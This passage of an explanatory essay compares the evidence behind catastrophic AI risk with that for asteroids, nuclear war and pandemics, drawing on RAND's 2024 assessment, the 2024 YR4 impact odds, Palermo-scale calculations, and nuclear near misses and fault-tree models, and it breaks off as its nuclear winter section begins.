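# Is the case for catastrophic AI risk as concrete and well evidenced as the case for nuclear war, pandemics and asteroids?

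## The comparison and how to grade it

A global catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that seriously harms or sets back human civilisation worldwide. Nuclear war, pandemics and asteroid impacts are the standard examples. Artificial intelligence had appeared on academic lists of such dangers for years, but the comparison became a public argument on May 30, 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. The statement called for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to become a global priority, "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Fortune (2023) reported that more than 300 people had signed it by the day it appeared.

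The sentence carried weight because of who signed it. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. No leader of Meta signed. The sentence is about priority and contains no probability or account of how extinction would happen. The press release's headline went further and put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", and the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, called for the kind of conversation that nuclear scientists had before anyone had built an atomic bomb.

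Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, objected within days. He wrote in *Existential Risk?* (2023) that he respected several of the signatories but struggled to see any meaningful risk of extinction, and that he would ask people who did. He reported their answers in *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*, in the Halloween issue of his newsletter, The Batch. They worried that a malicious person could use AI to make a biological weapon, or that an AI system could wipe out humans through inattention, as humans have wiped out other species. Ng found these arguments "frustratingly vague and nonspecific". He thought they amounted to "it could happen", which nobody can disprove, just as he could not prove that radio waves leaking from Earth will never lead hostile aliens here.

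Nello Cristianini, a professor of artificial intelligence at the University of Bath, had made a similar complaint in the week of the statement. He wrote in *How Could AI Drive Humanity Extinct?* that the signatories had offered "no tangible scenario". He went through the eight categories of risk on the Center's website and could see a possible route to extinction only from weaponisation. He argued that it was up to those who made the claim to explain the rest. Other critics contrast AI with the older dangers, arguing that people know how a nuclear war or a pandemic kills and have past cases to study.

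### Catastrophe and extinction

In 2022 the US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which required the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophes that could occur in the next 30 years. The agencies asked RAND, a policy research organisation, to carry out the assessment, and RAND published it as the *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024).

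Congress defined global catastrophic risk as the risk of significant harm to civilisation on a global scale, and existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction". The philosopher Nick Bostrom had earlier defined existential risk more broadly, to include outcomes in which people survive but their prospects are drastically and permanently reduced. Much of the argument about AI depends on the broader definition, so existential risk here means the risk of human extinction, or of a collapse or loss of control from which humanity never recovers. Loss of control means a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests.

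A common numerical threshold for catastrophe, given in a paper submitted to the United Nations' disaster-reduction office, is 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of damage. Willis and colleagues point out that the influenza pandemic of 1918–1920 meets this threshold, as do several wars and famines. Taken literally, the threshold would also include cancer, which kills about 10 million people every year, so people who use it are tacitly assuming a new and sudden event. That assumption fits poorly with some accounts of AI catastrophe, in which societies gradually hand over more of their critical infrastructure and the harm accumulates. Willis and colleagues also count slow harm of this sort.

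The difference between the two terms matters for the 2023 comparison. Nuclear weapons and pandemics have killed people in large numbers, but neither has caused human extinction, and whether either could is an open question. The signatories therefore compared AI's most extreme outcome with two dangers that have so far caused lesser harm. Pandemics have killed 10 million people before and AI has not, but there is no precedent for human extinction from any of these dangers.

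Someone can doubt that AI could cause extinction and still accept that it could cause a lesser catastrophe. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* treats extinction by a rogue AI as purely hypothetical, but accepts in the same passage that misuse of non-superintelligent AI could cause "even massive death".

The aftermath of a catastrophe is poorly understood, whatever the cause. Willis and colleagues have medium confidence in current knowledge of recovery from a global catastrophe, because there are some historical cases. They have low confidence in current knowledge of how a catastrophe would lead to the collapse of civilisation, or how a collapse would lead to extinction. By low confidence they mean that the best current account could easily change, not that the outcome is improbable.

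### Concreteness and evidence

Ng made two charges in his Halloween letter. "Vague and nonspecific" is about concreteness, meaning how specifically someone describes a step, whether or not there is evidence for it. In his closing lines he also called the fears "unsubstantiated", which is about evidence. An advocate who answers one charge has not answered the other, as Ng's own example shows. His story about radio waves is quite concrete, but no evidence supports the idea that aliens will detect a signal from Earth, travel here and kill everyone.

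Conversely, a danger can have strong support but vague last steps. Geologists have clear evidence that supereruptions, the largest class of volcanic explosion, happen roughly once in 15,000 years, and they understand the regional effects. It is much less clear how one would affect climate, harvests and governments worldwide.

Detail can mislead. Each added detail makes a scenario more vivid but less probable, because one more thing has to come true. But a danger that could arise in many ways can be more likely than any single scenario describing it, so demanding one exact scenario is not quite a fair test. It helps to break the scenario into its parts and examine each one separately.

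A threat model is a step-by-step account of how a source of danger would lead to a stated harm, and it has five links: source, triggering event, spread to global scale, mass harm, and failure to recover. For nuclear war, the source is the arsenals, and the triggering event might be a false alarm in a crisis. The fighting then has to spread beyond one city or region. Mass harm follows from the explosions and, some researchers argue, from failed harvests afterwards. Failure to recover would mean that the survivors never rebuild. For AI, the source might be a system that pursues aims its developers did not intend (misalignment) or a person who can do more harm with AI's help (uplift). The remaining links are the same, and a critic can ask about each of them separately.

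The probability of a chain is the product of the probabilities of its links, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones held. A single poorly known link can therefore make the total very uncertain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that four links each have a probability of 1 in 2 and the fifth is anywhere between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2. The total is then anywhere between 1 in 16,000 and 1 in 32, however carefully researchers have studied the other four links.

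Support for a link can come from four places:

- **Historical record.** Analysts count past cases. The set of cases they count is the reference class.
- **Measurement or experiment.** Astronomers survey the sky, virologists study pathogens, and evaluators test AI systems that exist now.
- **Tested theory.** A model has already predicted other things correctly, as orbital mechanics has.
- **Expert judgement.** Informed people say what they expect, often as a subjective probability, a number that states a degree of belief and need not come from a frequency or a tested model.

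The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use a similar division to criticise numerical estimates of AI risk in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They argue that a forecaster can persuade a sceptic by induction from past cases, by deduction from a reliable model, or by asking for trust in a personal judgement. Forecasts of asteroid impacts can combine the first two, because the system is purely physical. They think forecasts of AI extinction can use neither, and that a subjective number merely lets the forecaster avoid explaining it. Hickman defends such numbers in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024), arguing that they let people keep track of who predicts well.

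Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that no reference class is ever clearly the correct one and that analysts rely on intuition to choose, so the lack of one for AI is "a matter of degree, not kind". Even the estimates that look most like counting therefore involve some expert judgement, and it is more useful to ask how much each link depends on it.

### RAND's grades

Willis and colleagues covered six dangers: AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and supervolcanoes. They ran structured searches of the unclassified literature, summarised what they found and judged the quality of the evidence. Their findings on the four dangers compared here are below.

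| Danger | Likelihood | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Deeply uncertain; depends on human decisions about safety and use, among other things | Little empirical evidence and little rigorous modelling |
| Asteroids and comets | An object about 3 km wide, enough for global devastation, roughly every 10 million years | A geologic record of major impacts, plus astronomical observation |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century range from negligible to above 80% | Good understanding of direct effects; indirect effects less predictable, though better studied than those of many other dangers |
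| Pandemics | Human behaviour raises it; science may lower the severity | Strong evidence that natural pandemics will increase; little on laboratory accidents or engineered pathogens |

AI comes out worst, as the critics would expect, but the verdicts do not all concern the same links. For nuclear war, Willis and colleagues graded what is known about the effects of the weapons. The chance that a war starts is much less certain, with estimates ranging from negligible to above 80%. Their verdict on pandemics has two parts, and the part on accidental and engineered outbreaks is much like their verdict on AI. Anyone who sets AI apart for lack of evidence has to explain why engineered pandemics should not be set apart too.

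The low grade for AI is not due to a shortage of publications. In one database, Web of Science, the team's search terms for catastrophic risk returned 88 papers for AI, 114 for nuclear war and 16 for supervolcanoes. Yet the team found clear scientific evidence that supervolcanic eruptions of the relevant size occur. Keyword counts are crude, but these show that the amount written about a danger does not always match the strength of the evidence for it.

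Those searches stopped at 2023, so the 2024 grade for AI rests on older literature. Since then, developers and outside investigators have published experiments on AI systems and reports on real incidents. "Little empirical evidence" now understates the evidence on the source and the triggering event. There is far less new evidence on mass harm and failure to recover, though a separate RAND team examined the question of extinction in 2025.

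Willis and colleagues also charted the quality of the evidence for each danger against the geographic extent of its consequences, from regional to global. They placed the dangers by qualitative judgement, so the distances between them are not measurements. The chart separates natural from intentional pandemics and divides asteroids into three sizes. AI appears twice, once as "unaligned artificial general intelligence", meaning a broadly capable system with the wrong aims, and once as AI's effects on existing risks.

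That second entry reflects the team's view that AI is peculiar in having no physical destructive effect of its own. It makes other dangers worse, either because malicious people use it or because systems fail in ways that are hard to detect and correct. In such cases, some of the evidence about those other dangers also applies to AI. If AI helped someone start an epidemic, the later stages would be those of any epidemic, which epidemiologists have long studied. Much less of the existing evidence applies to an AI system that takes control on its own account. The team's list of countermeasures reflects this difficulty. It has nothing for AI under response and recovery, because the pathways and outcomes were too uncertain to plan for. It does include measures for earlier stages, such as human oversight of high-risk decisions and the ability to roll a system back.

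### Why RAND did not rank the dangers by probability

Willis and colleagues asked the same questions about every danger, following each from cause to consequence and noting which steps people understand better or worse. They did not multiply each danger's probability by its consequences and compare the products, as risk analysts often do, for two reasons. First, the evidence behind the probabilities is sparse, because AI is new, supereruptions are rare and ancient, and the processes behind extreme climate change are poorly understood. They thought formal surveys of experts would not fix this, and they expected to have low confidence in any such estimate for the foreseeable future. Second, they argued that the dangers arise from very different processes and rest on different kinds of evidence, so a single scale "would submerge more information than it would reveal".

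The official comparison found good enough evidence to call a catastrophe very unlikely only for asteroids and supervolcanoes. For the other four risks, which include nuclear war, pandemics and AI, it concluded that deep uncertainty rules out a reliable assessment. Deep uncertainty means that experts cannot agree on the model, the probabilities or even the list of outcomes. This supports the critics less than they might hope, because nuclear war and pandemics, the two dangers that the signatories named alongside AI in 2023, also lack a dependable probability.

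The refusal has a drawback, because governments still have to divide money and attention among these risks. A minister who funds asteroid surveys ahead of AI testing has compared the two, even if nobody wrote down a number. The team did not entirely avoid the problem either. They listed the risk from AI as increasing over the next decade, but wrote in the accompanying text that the uncertainties made the change hard to determine with any confidence.

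Willis and colleagues also use "aleatory" and "epistemic" almost the other way round from standard risk analysis. Risk analysts normally call uncertainty aleatory when it comes from chance variation that would remain even if they had the right model, like the next roll of a fair die, and epistemic when it comes from a lack of knowledge that further research could in principle reduce. Willis and colleagues use aleatory for what is knowable and epistemic for what is "both unknown and not knowable", with the likelihood of nuclear war as their example of the latter. A reader who carries their usage into other work will misjudge what research can achieve. In the standard sense, most of the uncertainty about AI catastrophe is epistemic, because people do not know how future systems will behave or how well safeguards will hold, and they can investigate both.

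## Asteroids: a probability built from counts and physics

Willis and colleagues trusted the evidence enough to call a global asteroid disaster very unlikely, even though nobody has ever observed one. Astronomers estimate the risk by counting the asteroids whose orbits bring them near Earth, working out how often such objects hit, and calculating how much energy they would release.

### From counts to impact rates

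Survey telescopes photograph the sky repeatedly and detect asteroids as points of light that move against the stars. An asteroid's brightness gives a rough size, and its movement gives an orbit. The catalogue is incomplete, so astronomers estimate how many objects they have missed. One way is to check how often a survey detects asteroids that are already in the catalogue. If 95 of every 100 large asteroids a telescope detects are already catalogued, the catalogue is probably about 95% complete at that size, with some correction for orbits that are hard to observe.

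NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* lists 874 known asteroids larger than 1 km and an estimated 50 still to find, so astronomers have found about 95% of them. They have also found 11,373 asteroids larger than 140 m, or about 45%, and expect another 14,000. In February 2026, NASA's planetary defence officer, Kelly Fast, put that share at about 40% of 25,000 (The Washington Times, 2026). According to the European Space Agency's *Newsletter March 2025*, astronomers know of fewer than 20,000 of the roughly half a million asteroids about 60 m across.

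Researchers use orbital mechanics to turn these counts into impact rates. To use invented numbers, if each of 1,000 asteroids had a 1 in a billion chance of hitting Earth in a given year, one of them would hit about once in a million years. Craters on the Earth and Moon provide a separate check over much longer periods. Researchers can count impacts by the smallest objects directly, using satellites and instruments that detect low-frequency sound. The University of Western Ontario's *Impact Hazard & NEO Flux* reports that a car-sized rock hits the atmosphere about once a year and a house-sized one every few decades.

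The damage depends mainly on the energy, which is half the mass times the square of the speed. An asteroid ten times as wide has about a thousand times the mass, and so a thousand times the energy at the same speed. Willis and colleagues give these average intervals between impacts:

| Diameter | Area devastated | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| About 30 m | A city | 100 years |
| About 300 m | A country | 100,000 years |
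| About 3 km | The whole world | 10 million years |

A 3 km asteroid hits Earth once every 10 million years on average, which means a chance of about 1 in 100,000 per century. The estimate for the coming century is lower because astronomers have found about 95% of the asteroids over 1 km, and none of these has a significant chance of hitting Earth in the next hundred years. If only the undiscovered 5% pose a risk, the chance of a 3 km asteroid hitting this century falls to about 1 in 2 million.

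### The case of 2024 YR4

For a known asteroid, astronomers can calculate the chance of an impact on a particular day. They did this publicly for 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 m wide that a telescope in Chile detected on 27 December 2024, two days after its closest pass by Earth. *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025) reconstructs the episode for NASA from emails and interviews with 36 specialists.

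Three centres, one at NASA, one at ESA and one run separately in Italy, independently calculated the probability that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth on 22 December 2032. Many slightly different orbits fitted the first measurements, so the centres projected these orbits forward to that date. The impact probability was the share of orbits that ended in a collision, weighted by how well each fitted the measurements. It began at about 0.05%, passed 1% in late January and peaked on 18 February 2025, when NASA calculated 3.1%, ESA 2.8% and the third centre 2.3%. According to NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025), 3.1% was the highest probability the agency had ever recorded for an object of this size or larger.

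Was 3.1% a lot? A group including Milani, Valsecchi and Yeomans had proposed the Palermo scale in 2002 to answer questions like this. Astronomers use it to compare one predicted impact with the background risk, meaning the chance that some other object at least as energetic hits Earth first:

PS = log10(P / (f × T)), where f = 0.03 × E^(−0.8)

P is the impact probability, T is the number of years until the possible impact, E is the energy in megatons of TNT, and f is the expected number of impacts per year with at least that energy. A value of 0 means that the predicted impact is as likely as a background impact, −2 means it is a hundredth as likely, and +2 means it is a hundred times as likely.

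For YR4 at its peak, P was 0.031 and T was 7.84 years. Astronomy's *Asteroid 2024 YR4's odds of hitting Earth in 2032* gives the energy as 7.7 megatons. The calculation then runs as follows:

- f = 0.03 × 7.7^(−0.8) ≈ 0.0059 impacts a year, or one in about 170 years.
- f × T ≈ 0.046, the background risk up to December 2032.
- P / (f × T) ≈ 0.67, and its logarithm is about −0.17.

Even when its estimated risk was highest, YR4 was about two-thirds as likely to hit Earth by that date as some other object of equal or greater energy. ESA published a value of −0.20, close to what the formula gives with ESA's probability of 2.8%.

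The result barely changes with the energy. *Preliminary Analysis into the Feasibility of Missions to Asteroid 2024 YR4* (2025) assumes a mass of 290 million kg, which at the predicted speed of 17 km a second gives about 10 megatons and a Palermo value of −0.08. The background rate matters much more. ESA's newsletter gives an interval of a few centuries between impacts by objects of this size, but slides from a February 2025 meeting, published by the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN, 2025), give an average of about 5,000 years. With that interval the Palermo value would be +1.3, which means YR4 would have been about twenty times as threatening as the background.

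So specialists agreed closely on the orbit of one asteroid but used very different estimates of how often such asteroids hit Earth. The disagreement did not affect the 3.1%, which came from tracking YR4. It also concerns asteroids large enough to destroy a city, which surveys have mostly not covered. Specialists have less room to disagree about asteroids of 1 km and above, because the count of those is nearly complete.

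### How observations settled the question

The probability rose for seven weeks and then collapsed. Better measurements caused both changes, although to many people the rise looked like a danger getting worse. Suppose that YR4's possible positions on the day form a line 100 Earth-widths long, with Earth somewhere on it. The chance of a hit is then about 1%. If better measurements halve the line and Earth is still on it, the chance doubles, although the asteroid has not changed course. Once the line no longer reaches Earth, the chance is zero. In January, Davide Farnocchia, who calculated the odds at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, estimated a 70% chance that the figure would pass 1%.

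New measurements cut the probability of an impact to 1.5% on 19 February and 0.28% a day later. IAWN (2025) reported that by 24 February it had fallen to 1 in 26,000, with no significant prospect of an impact for a century. Space agencies had meanwhile put off planning a deflection mission until late April or May, because more observations were coming and they would lose little time by waiting.

A collision with the Moon remained possible, and its probability reached 4.3%. Astronomers had expected to wait until 2028 for another look, but a team found two short periods in February 2026 when the James Webb Space Telescope might detect the asteroid. The telescope did detect it, and NASA (2026) now expects YR4 to pass 21,200 km from the Moon. *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4* (Farnocchia, 2026) reports that the same data rule out any impact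 on the Earth or Moon for at least 100 years.

The YR4 estimate worked about as well as a probability estimate can. Three groups calculated it separately and explained in advance how it might change, and new data then settled whether the asteroid would hit Earth. But this took good instruments and some luck. If astronomers had collected too little data before YR4 faded from view, the odds of an Earth impact might have stayed at a few per cent until 2028. Borzych also thinks that in earlier decades they would have missed the asteroid or lost it before they could establish its orbit. The work was also easier because an asteroid has no plans and does not react to being watched, which is one reason Narayanan and Kapoor think such methods do not carry over to AI.

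### How the danger came to be accepted

In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez, his geologist son Walter, and the chemists Frank Asaro and Helen Michel published a paper in Science about a thin layer of clay laid down when the dinosaurs died out, 66 million years ago. At sites in Italy, Denmark and New Zealand, the clay contained far more iridium than the rock above and below it. Iridium is rare in Earth's crust but more common in meteorites. The four scientists estimated from the amount of iridium that an asteroid about 10 km wide had hit Earth. They proposed that dust from the impact had blocked the sunlight and stopped plants from growing.

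Many palaeontologists were sceptical, and nobody had found a crater of the right age and size. In 1991 geologists identified one, about 180 km across and buried deep under later sediment, at Chicxulub on Mexico's Yucatán peninsula. In July 1994 astronomers watched fragments of comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 hit Jupiter and leave dark marks, some about as large as Earth, which showed that large impacts still happen.

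In 1992, two years before a comet struck Jupiter, a NASA working group published the Spaceguard Survey report, which Congress had requested. Its chapter *Hazard of Cosmic Impacts* put the chance of an impact large enough to destroy crops worldwide at very roughly 1 in 10,000 within a human lifetime. In 1998 NASA set itself the goal of finding 90% of the asteroids over 1 km within ten years. In 2005 Congress extended the search to objects over 140 m and gave NASA until 2020 to find 90% of them, but NASA missed the deadline. The astronomer Amy Mainzer told a congressional hearing in 2025 that the telescopes had not been sensitive enough, according to the Space Foundation. She expects a new space telescope, NEO Surveyor, to reach the goal in 10 to 12 years. It will launch in September 2027 at the earliest.

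Scientists and governments therefore accepted the danger without a human precedent for global harm. They had physical traces of an impact that coincided with a mass extinction, a matching crater, and a collision on another planet that anyone with a decent telescope could see. Critics of AI risk are right that this evidence is unusually good, but it accumulated over more than a decade, and the first official estimate of the risk came before the planetary collision.

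### Deflection

In September 2022 NASA tested whether people could push an asteroid off course. It crashed the DART spacecraft at about 14,000 miles an hour into Dimorphos, a small moon of a larger asteroid. Telescopes on Earth showed that the impact had shortened Dimorphos's orbit, previously just under 12 hours, by about 33 minutes. NASA had set 73 seconds as the minimum for success.

The push was larger than the spacecraft alone could have delivered, because debris flying off the surface also pushed Dimorphos. Engineers account for this by multiplying the spacecraft's momentum by a factor, β. *Preliminary Analysis* then divides the result by the asteroid's mass to get its change in speed. With a β of 3, which is within the range found for DART, an impactor of tens to hundreds of kilograms could have shifted YR4 by 1,000 km by 2032 if it had launched in late 2027 or at most times in 2028.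 Earth's radius is about 6,400 km, though, so an asteroid heading for the middle of the planet would need a much harder push.

DART showed that a real asteroid can be deflected, but the Washington Times reported in 2026 that humanity had no way to deflect the many untracked asteroids that could destroy a city. A 3 km asteroid is 50 times as wide as YR4 and has roughly 125,000 times the mass, so deflecting it with the same warning would take an impactor roughly 125,000 times as heavy. Decades of warning would help, and the surveys make that likely for large asteroids.

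### Where the estimate weakens

Comets are the main gap in the count. Long-period comets spend nearly all their time far beyond the planets, where surveys cannot see them, so they may give only months or a few years of warning. *Hazard of Cosmic Impacts* called their contribution particularly uncertain, and noted that they generally arrive faster than asteroids and so hit with more energy for their size. It still considered asteroids the source of most impacts.

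The effects on people are even less certain. For a small asteroid, modellers can calculate how it breaks up, then estimate the blast, heat and waves and how many people live in the affected area, as NASA (2026) describes for a hypothetical exercise. They can compare their results with real events, such as the explosion of an asteroid about 20 m wide over Chelyabinsk, Russia, in 2013. It released about half a megaton of energy, damaged more than 7,200 buildings and injured more than 1,500 people.

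No such check exists for worldwide crop failure. The 1992 lifetime estimate of 1 in 10,000, assuming a 75-year life, implies one crop-destroying impact about every 750,000 years. That is more than ten times as often as Willis and colleagues expect a 3 km asteroid to hit. Part of the gap may come from older counts, but much of it depends on how large an impact must be to make harvests fail everywhere. An object that hits every 750,000 years would be a little under 1 km wide, based on the intervals Willis and colleagues give. Nobody has directly measured the threshold for worldwide crop failure, which would also depend on food stocks, trade and the season.

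The Chicxulub extinction does not show whether people would survive an asteroid impact. That asteroid was about three times as wide as the 3 km objects in the table, and people have stored grain to eat, which the animals it killed did not. Willis and colleagues list human extinction only as a potential result of a large impact.

| Link | Main support | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Source: asteroids and comets that can reach Earth | Surveys, checked against craters | Strong for asteroids over 1 km, partial for smaller ones, weak for long-period comets |
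| Triggering event: an object on course to hit | Orbital mechanics and repeated measurement | Strong for any object that astronomers can track |
| Spread to global scale: dust and soot block sunlight | The extinction 66 million years ago, and climate models | Moderate, because the threshold size is uncertain |
| Mass harm: harvests fail and people starve | Models of crops and food supply | Moderate for the largest impacts, weak near the threshold |
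| Failure to recover | Expert judgement | Weak |

The links graded weak, at the bottom, matter little to the overall estimate because the links graded strong already make it very small. Even if a 3 km impact were certain to end civilisation, the long-run chance of that happening would be only about 1 in 100,000 per century.

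## Nuclear war: known weapons, uncertain triggers, disputed climate effects

The evidence on nuclear war is uneven. Physicists understand the weapons well, but analysts can estimate the chance of a war only indirectly because, unlike an asteroid impact, it would start with a human decision that no equation predicts. Climate scientists disagree about whether smoke from burning cities would ruin harvests worldwide.

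### The weapons and what they do

Kristensen and Korda estimate in *World nuclear forces* (2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace institute SIPRI, that nine countries held 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 were in military stockpiles. Armed forces had deployed about 4,012 with missiles and aircraft, and kept 2,100 to 2,200 of those on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American.

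These are estimates, but outsiders can check some of them. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command put Russia's stockpile at about 4,600 warheads. Kristensen and Korda think it is closer to 4,400, a difference of less than 5%. Checking will get harder because the last treaty that obliged Russia and the United States to declare their deployed strategic forces expired in February 2026.

The direct effects are also well understood. The United States destroyed two cities with nuclear weapons in 1945, and governments have since carried out more than 2,000 test explosions. Each weapon releases heat, a blast wave and radiation. The heat can burn people and start fires kilometres away, and the blast knocks down buildings and starts more fires. An analyst who knows the targets, the explosive power of the weapons and the local population can estimate how many people would die.

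Brian Toon, one of the scientists who first described nuclear winter, says in the abstract for CISAC's *Drell Lecture 2026* (2026) at Stanford University that these deaths are relatively easy to compute. He thinks explosions in populated areas could kill hundreds of millions of people, about ten times as many as fallout would. Willis and colleagues also say that hundreds of millions could die directly. A large nuclear war would therefore pass the threshold of 10 million deaths even without any effect on the climate.

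### Eighty years without a nuclear war

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. To turn that record into a probability, an analyst can treat each of the 80 years from 1946 to 2025 as a separate trial with the same unknown chance of war. Dividing no wars by 80 years gives zero, which is clearly too low, because a real danger can go unrealised for 80 years by luck. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a correction, which adds one to the number of events and two to the number of trials:

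(0 + 1) / (80 + 2) = 1/82 ≈ 1.2% a year

The additions follow from a starting assumption that every yearly probability between 0 and 100% is equally likely. That is an odd assumption about nuclear war, because it implies an average chance of 50% a year before anyone looks at the record. Another standard starting assumption, the Jeffreys prior, adds half an event and one trial, and gives about 0.6%. Keeping the first assumption but starting in 1945 and counting the bombing of Japan as a nuclear war gives 2/83, or about 2.4%. All these choices are defensible, and the highest estimate is four times the lowest.

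A second calculation does not need the starting assumption and shows which annual rates of war the record makes implausible. If the chance of war is p each year, the chance of 80 quiet years is (1 − p)^80. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3.7%, so at 95% confidence the record excludes only rates above that. A rate of 1% would produce 80 quiet years 45% of the time, and a rate of 0.1% would produce them 92% of the time. The record therefore does little to distinguish between these two rates, although over a century the first implies a 63% chance of war and the second a 10% chance.

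Both calculations assume constant conditions, but conditions have changed. One country had nuclear weapons in 1946, and nine have them now. The world's arsenals peaked at around 63,000 warheads in the mid-1980s (Tegmark, 2015, *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective*) and have since fallen by about four-fifths. The risk must have been higher during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 than in a typical month of the 1990s. An 80-year average will overstate the future risk if the most dangerous years are over, and understate it if another such crisis is coming.

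The 1.2% also covers any nuclear war, including one in which each side fires a single weapon. That figure is more than 100,000 times the yearly rate of 3 km asteroid impacts, but the two kinds of event are not equally destructive.

### Near misses

Analysts can get more out of the record by studying precursors, meaning lesser events in which some links of a catastrophe occurred and others did not. Three are especially well known:

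- **October 1962.** During the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to surface. Its captain had a nuclear torpedo and no contact with Moscow. By some accounts he wanted to fire it, and a senior officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it. The story rests mainly on what crew members recalled decades later, and historians dispute how close he came.
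- **September 1983.** Soviet warning satellites reported five American missiles on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged this to be a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. The satellites had picked up sunlight reflecting off clouds.
- **January 1995.** Russian radar operators detected a Norwegian research rocket that resembled a missile from an American submarine. The warning reached President Boris Yeltsin, and Russia did not launch. Norway had announced the flight in advance, but the notice had not reached the radar crew.

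Tegmark treats such events as evidence of danger. He argues that without Arkhipov and Petrov, a global nuclear war might already have happened, and that a computer in Petrov's place would have followed protocol and passed the alarm on.

The same history can support a more reassuring view, because no alarm led to a launch. The American warning system has three stages. When one type of sensor raises an alarm, operators hold a Missile Display Conference to investigate it. If a second type of sensor confirms the alarm, they call a Threat Assessment Conference. Only if they then have high confidence in the warning do they call a Missile Attack Conference and brief the president. From 1977 to 1983, there were between 43 and 255 first-stage conferences a year and either none or two at the second stage. Over the seven years, that makes at least 300 at the first stage and at most 14 at the second.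 No false alarm in the United States is known to have reached the third.

The choice between these views depends on what kept each alarm from escalating and whether it would work again. Checking satellite warnings against radar is a designed safeguard, and it should work next time. Petrov's judgement was partly a designed safeguard too, since the Soviet Union had put a person there to assess the warnings, but it was also partly luck that he was the one on duty.

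The safeguards could also fail together. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who studied these systems, found that American commanders gave equal weight to satellites, radar and political intelligence, and that any two were enough for high confidence that an attack was under way. In a crisis the intelligence would already point to an attack, so a false warning from one faulty sensor could be enough. Hundreds of alarms correctly dismissed in calm years are therefore weak evidence about what would happen in a crisis.

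### A fault tree for inadvertent war

In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) tried to estimate the probability of a nuclear war between the United States and Russia that starts when one side wrongly concludes that it is under attack and fires back. They used a fault tree, a diagram that starts from an accident and works backwards through the combinations of events that would cause it. Engineers use fault trees to work out how a nuclear power plant could fail. The model leaves out deliberate first strikes and unauthorised launches.

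On the main path through the tree, a false alarm occurs, it reaches the leaders, and they decide to launch. There is a shortcut in a crisis, when a first-stage alarm that operators cannot resolve in time may count as a sign of attack. Barrett and colleagues set out their inputs in an *Appendix and Supplement*, and the most important are below.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| First-stage false alarms | 43 to 255 a year | US records, 1977–1983 |
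| Second-stage false alarms | 0 or 2 a year | The same records |
| Time to resolve a first-stage alarm | 1 to 6 minutes | Earlier studies |
| Time for Russia to decide, long-range missiles from US territory | 2 to 20 minutes in calm periods | An earlier study |
| Time for Russia to decide, missiles from a nearby submarine | Effectively none | The same study |
| Chance that leaders launch after a false alarm reaches them, calm period | 1 in 3 on average | One case, in 1995 |
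| The same chance in a crisis | Anywhere from 0 to 1 | No cases |

The top of the table comes from measurements, but the bottom two rows are based on almost no data. They use the same reasoning as Laplace's rule, which gives (0 + 1) / (1 + 2), or 1 in 3, for one case with no launch, and 1 in 2 when there are no cases.

A crude version of the calculation gives about a 0.9% chance of launch a year, by multiplying one alarm in 37 years by a 1 in 3 chance that an alarm leads to a launch. Barrett and colleagues assumed that the warning systems had worked in roughly the same way for those 37 years, and in that time one false alarm, the Norwegian rocket, is known to have reached a head of state. The result is close to the 1.2% from the simple count of quiet years but does not independently confirm it, because both calculations apply Laplace's rule to very few cases.

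The full model treats each input as a range. A computer picks a value from every range, calculates the probability of war, and repeats this many times. Barrett and colleagues ran one version assuming that leaders might believe a false alarm at any time, and another assuming that they would believe one only in a crisis. Across both versions, the published results run from roughly 0.001% to 7% a year, about a 7,000-fold difference.

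The crude calculation also shows why near misses are hard to interpret, since each one is evidence both that alarms happen and that leaders do not act on them. If ten false alarms had reached a head of state in those 37 years without a launch, alarms would be ten times as frequent, but the estimated chance of launching after each one would fall from 1 in 3 to 1 in 12. The estimated yearly risk would be only two and a half times as high, rising from 0.9% to about 2.3%.

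A fault tree is still useful for finding weak points, even if nobody trusts its estimate of the total risk. For instance, it can show how much an extra ten minutes of decision time would help. Governments have made little use of this kind of analysis. Barrett wrote in a 2016 paper for RAND that the United States did not appear to have a consistently used method for assessing the risk of inadvertent war.

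### From a first strike to a large war

A nuclear war that begins with one weapon may stop there. Nuclear-armed countries have fought each other without using nuclear weapons, as the Soviet Union and China did in 1969 and India and Pakistan did in 1999 and 2025. But these conflicts are not evidence of how a war would unfold once nuclear weapons were used, because no two countries have ever exchanged nuclear strikes.

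Researchers deal with this uncertainty by choosing scenarios. *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a National Academies review that the US Congress requested, proposes four: 2,000 warheads between major powers, 400 between major powers, 150 between regional powers, and a single explosion. It assumes that each country would use about half its stockpile and keep the rest to deter others. It gives no probabilities, and warns that the number of warheads used in a real war could be considerably higher or lower.

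### How a war could cool the planet

In the early 1980s American and Soviet scientists calculated that a large nuclear war could darken and cool much of the Earth, an effect they called nuclear winter. The argument runs as follows:

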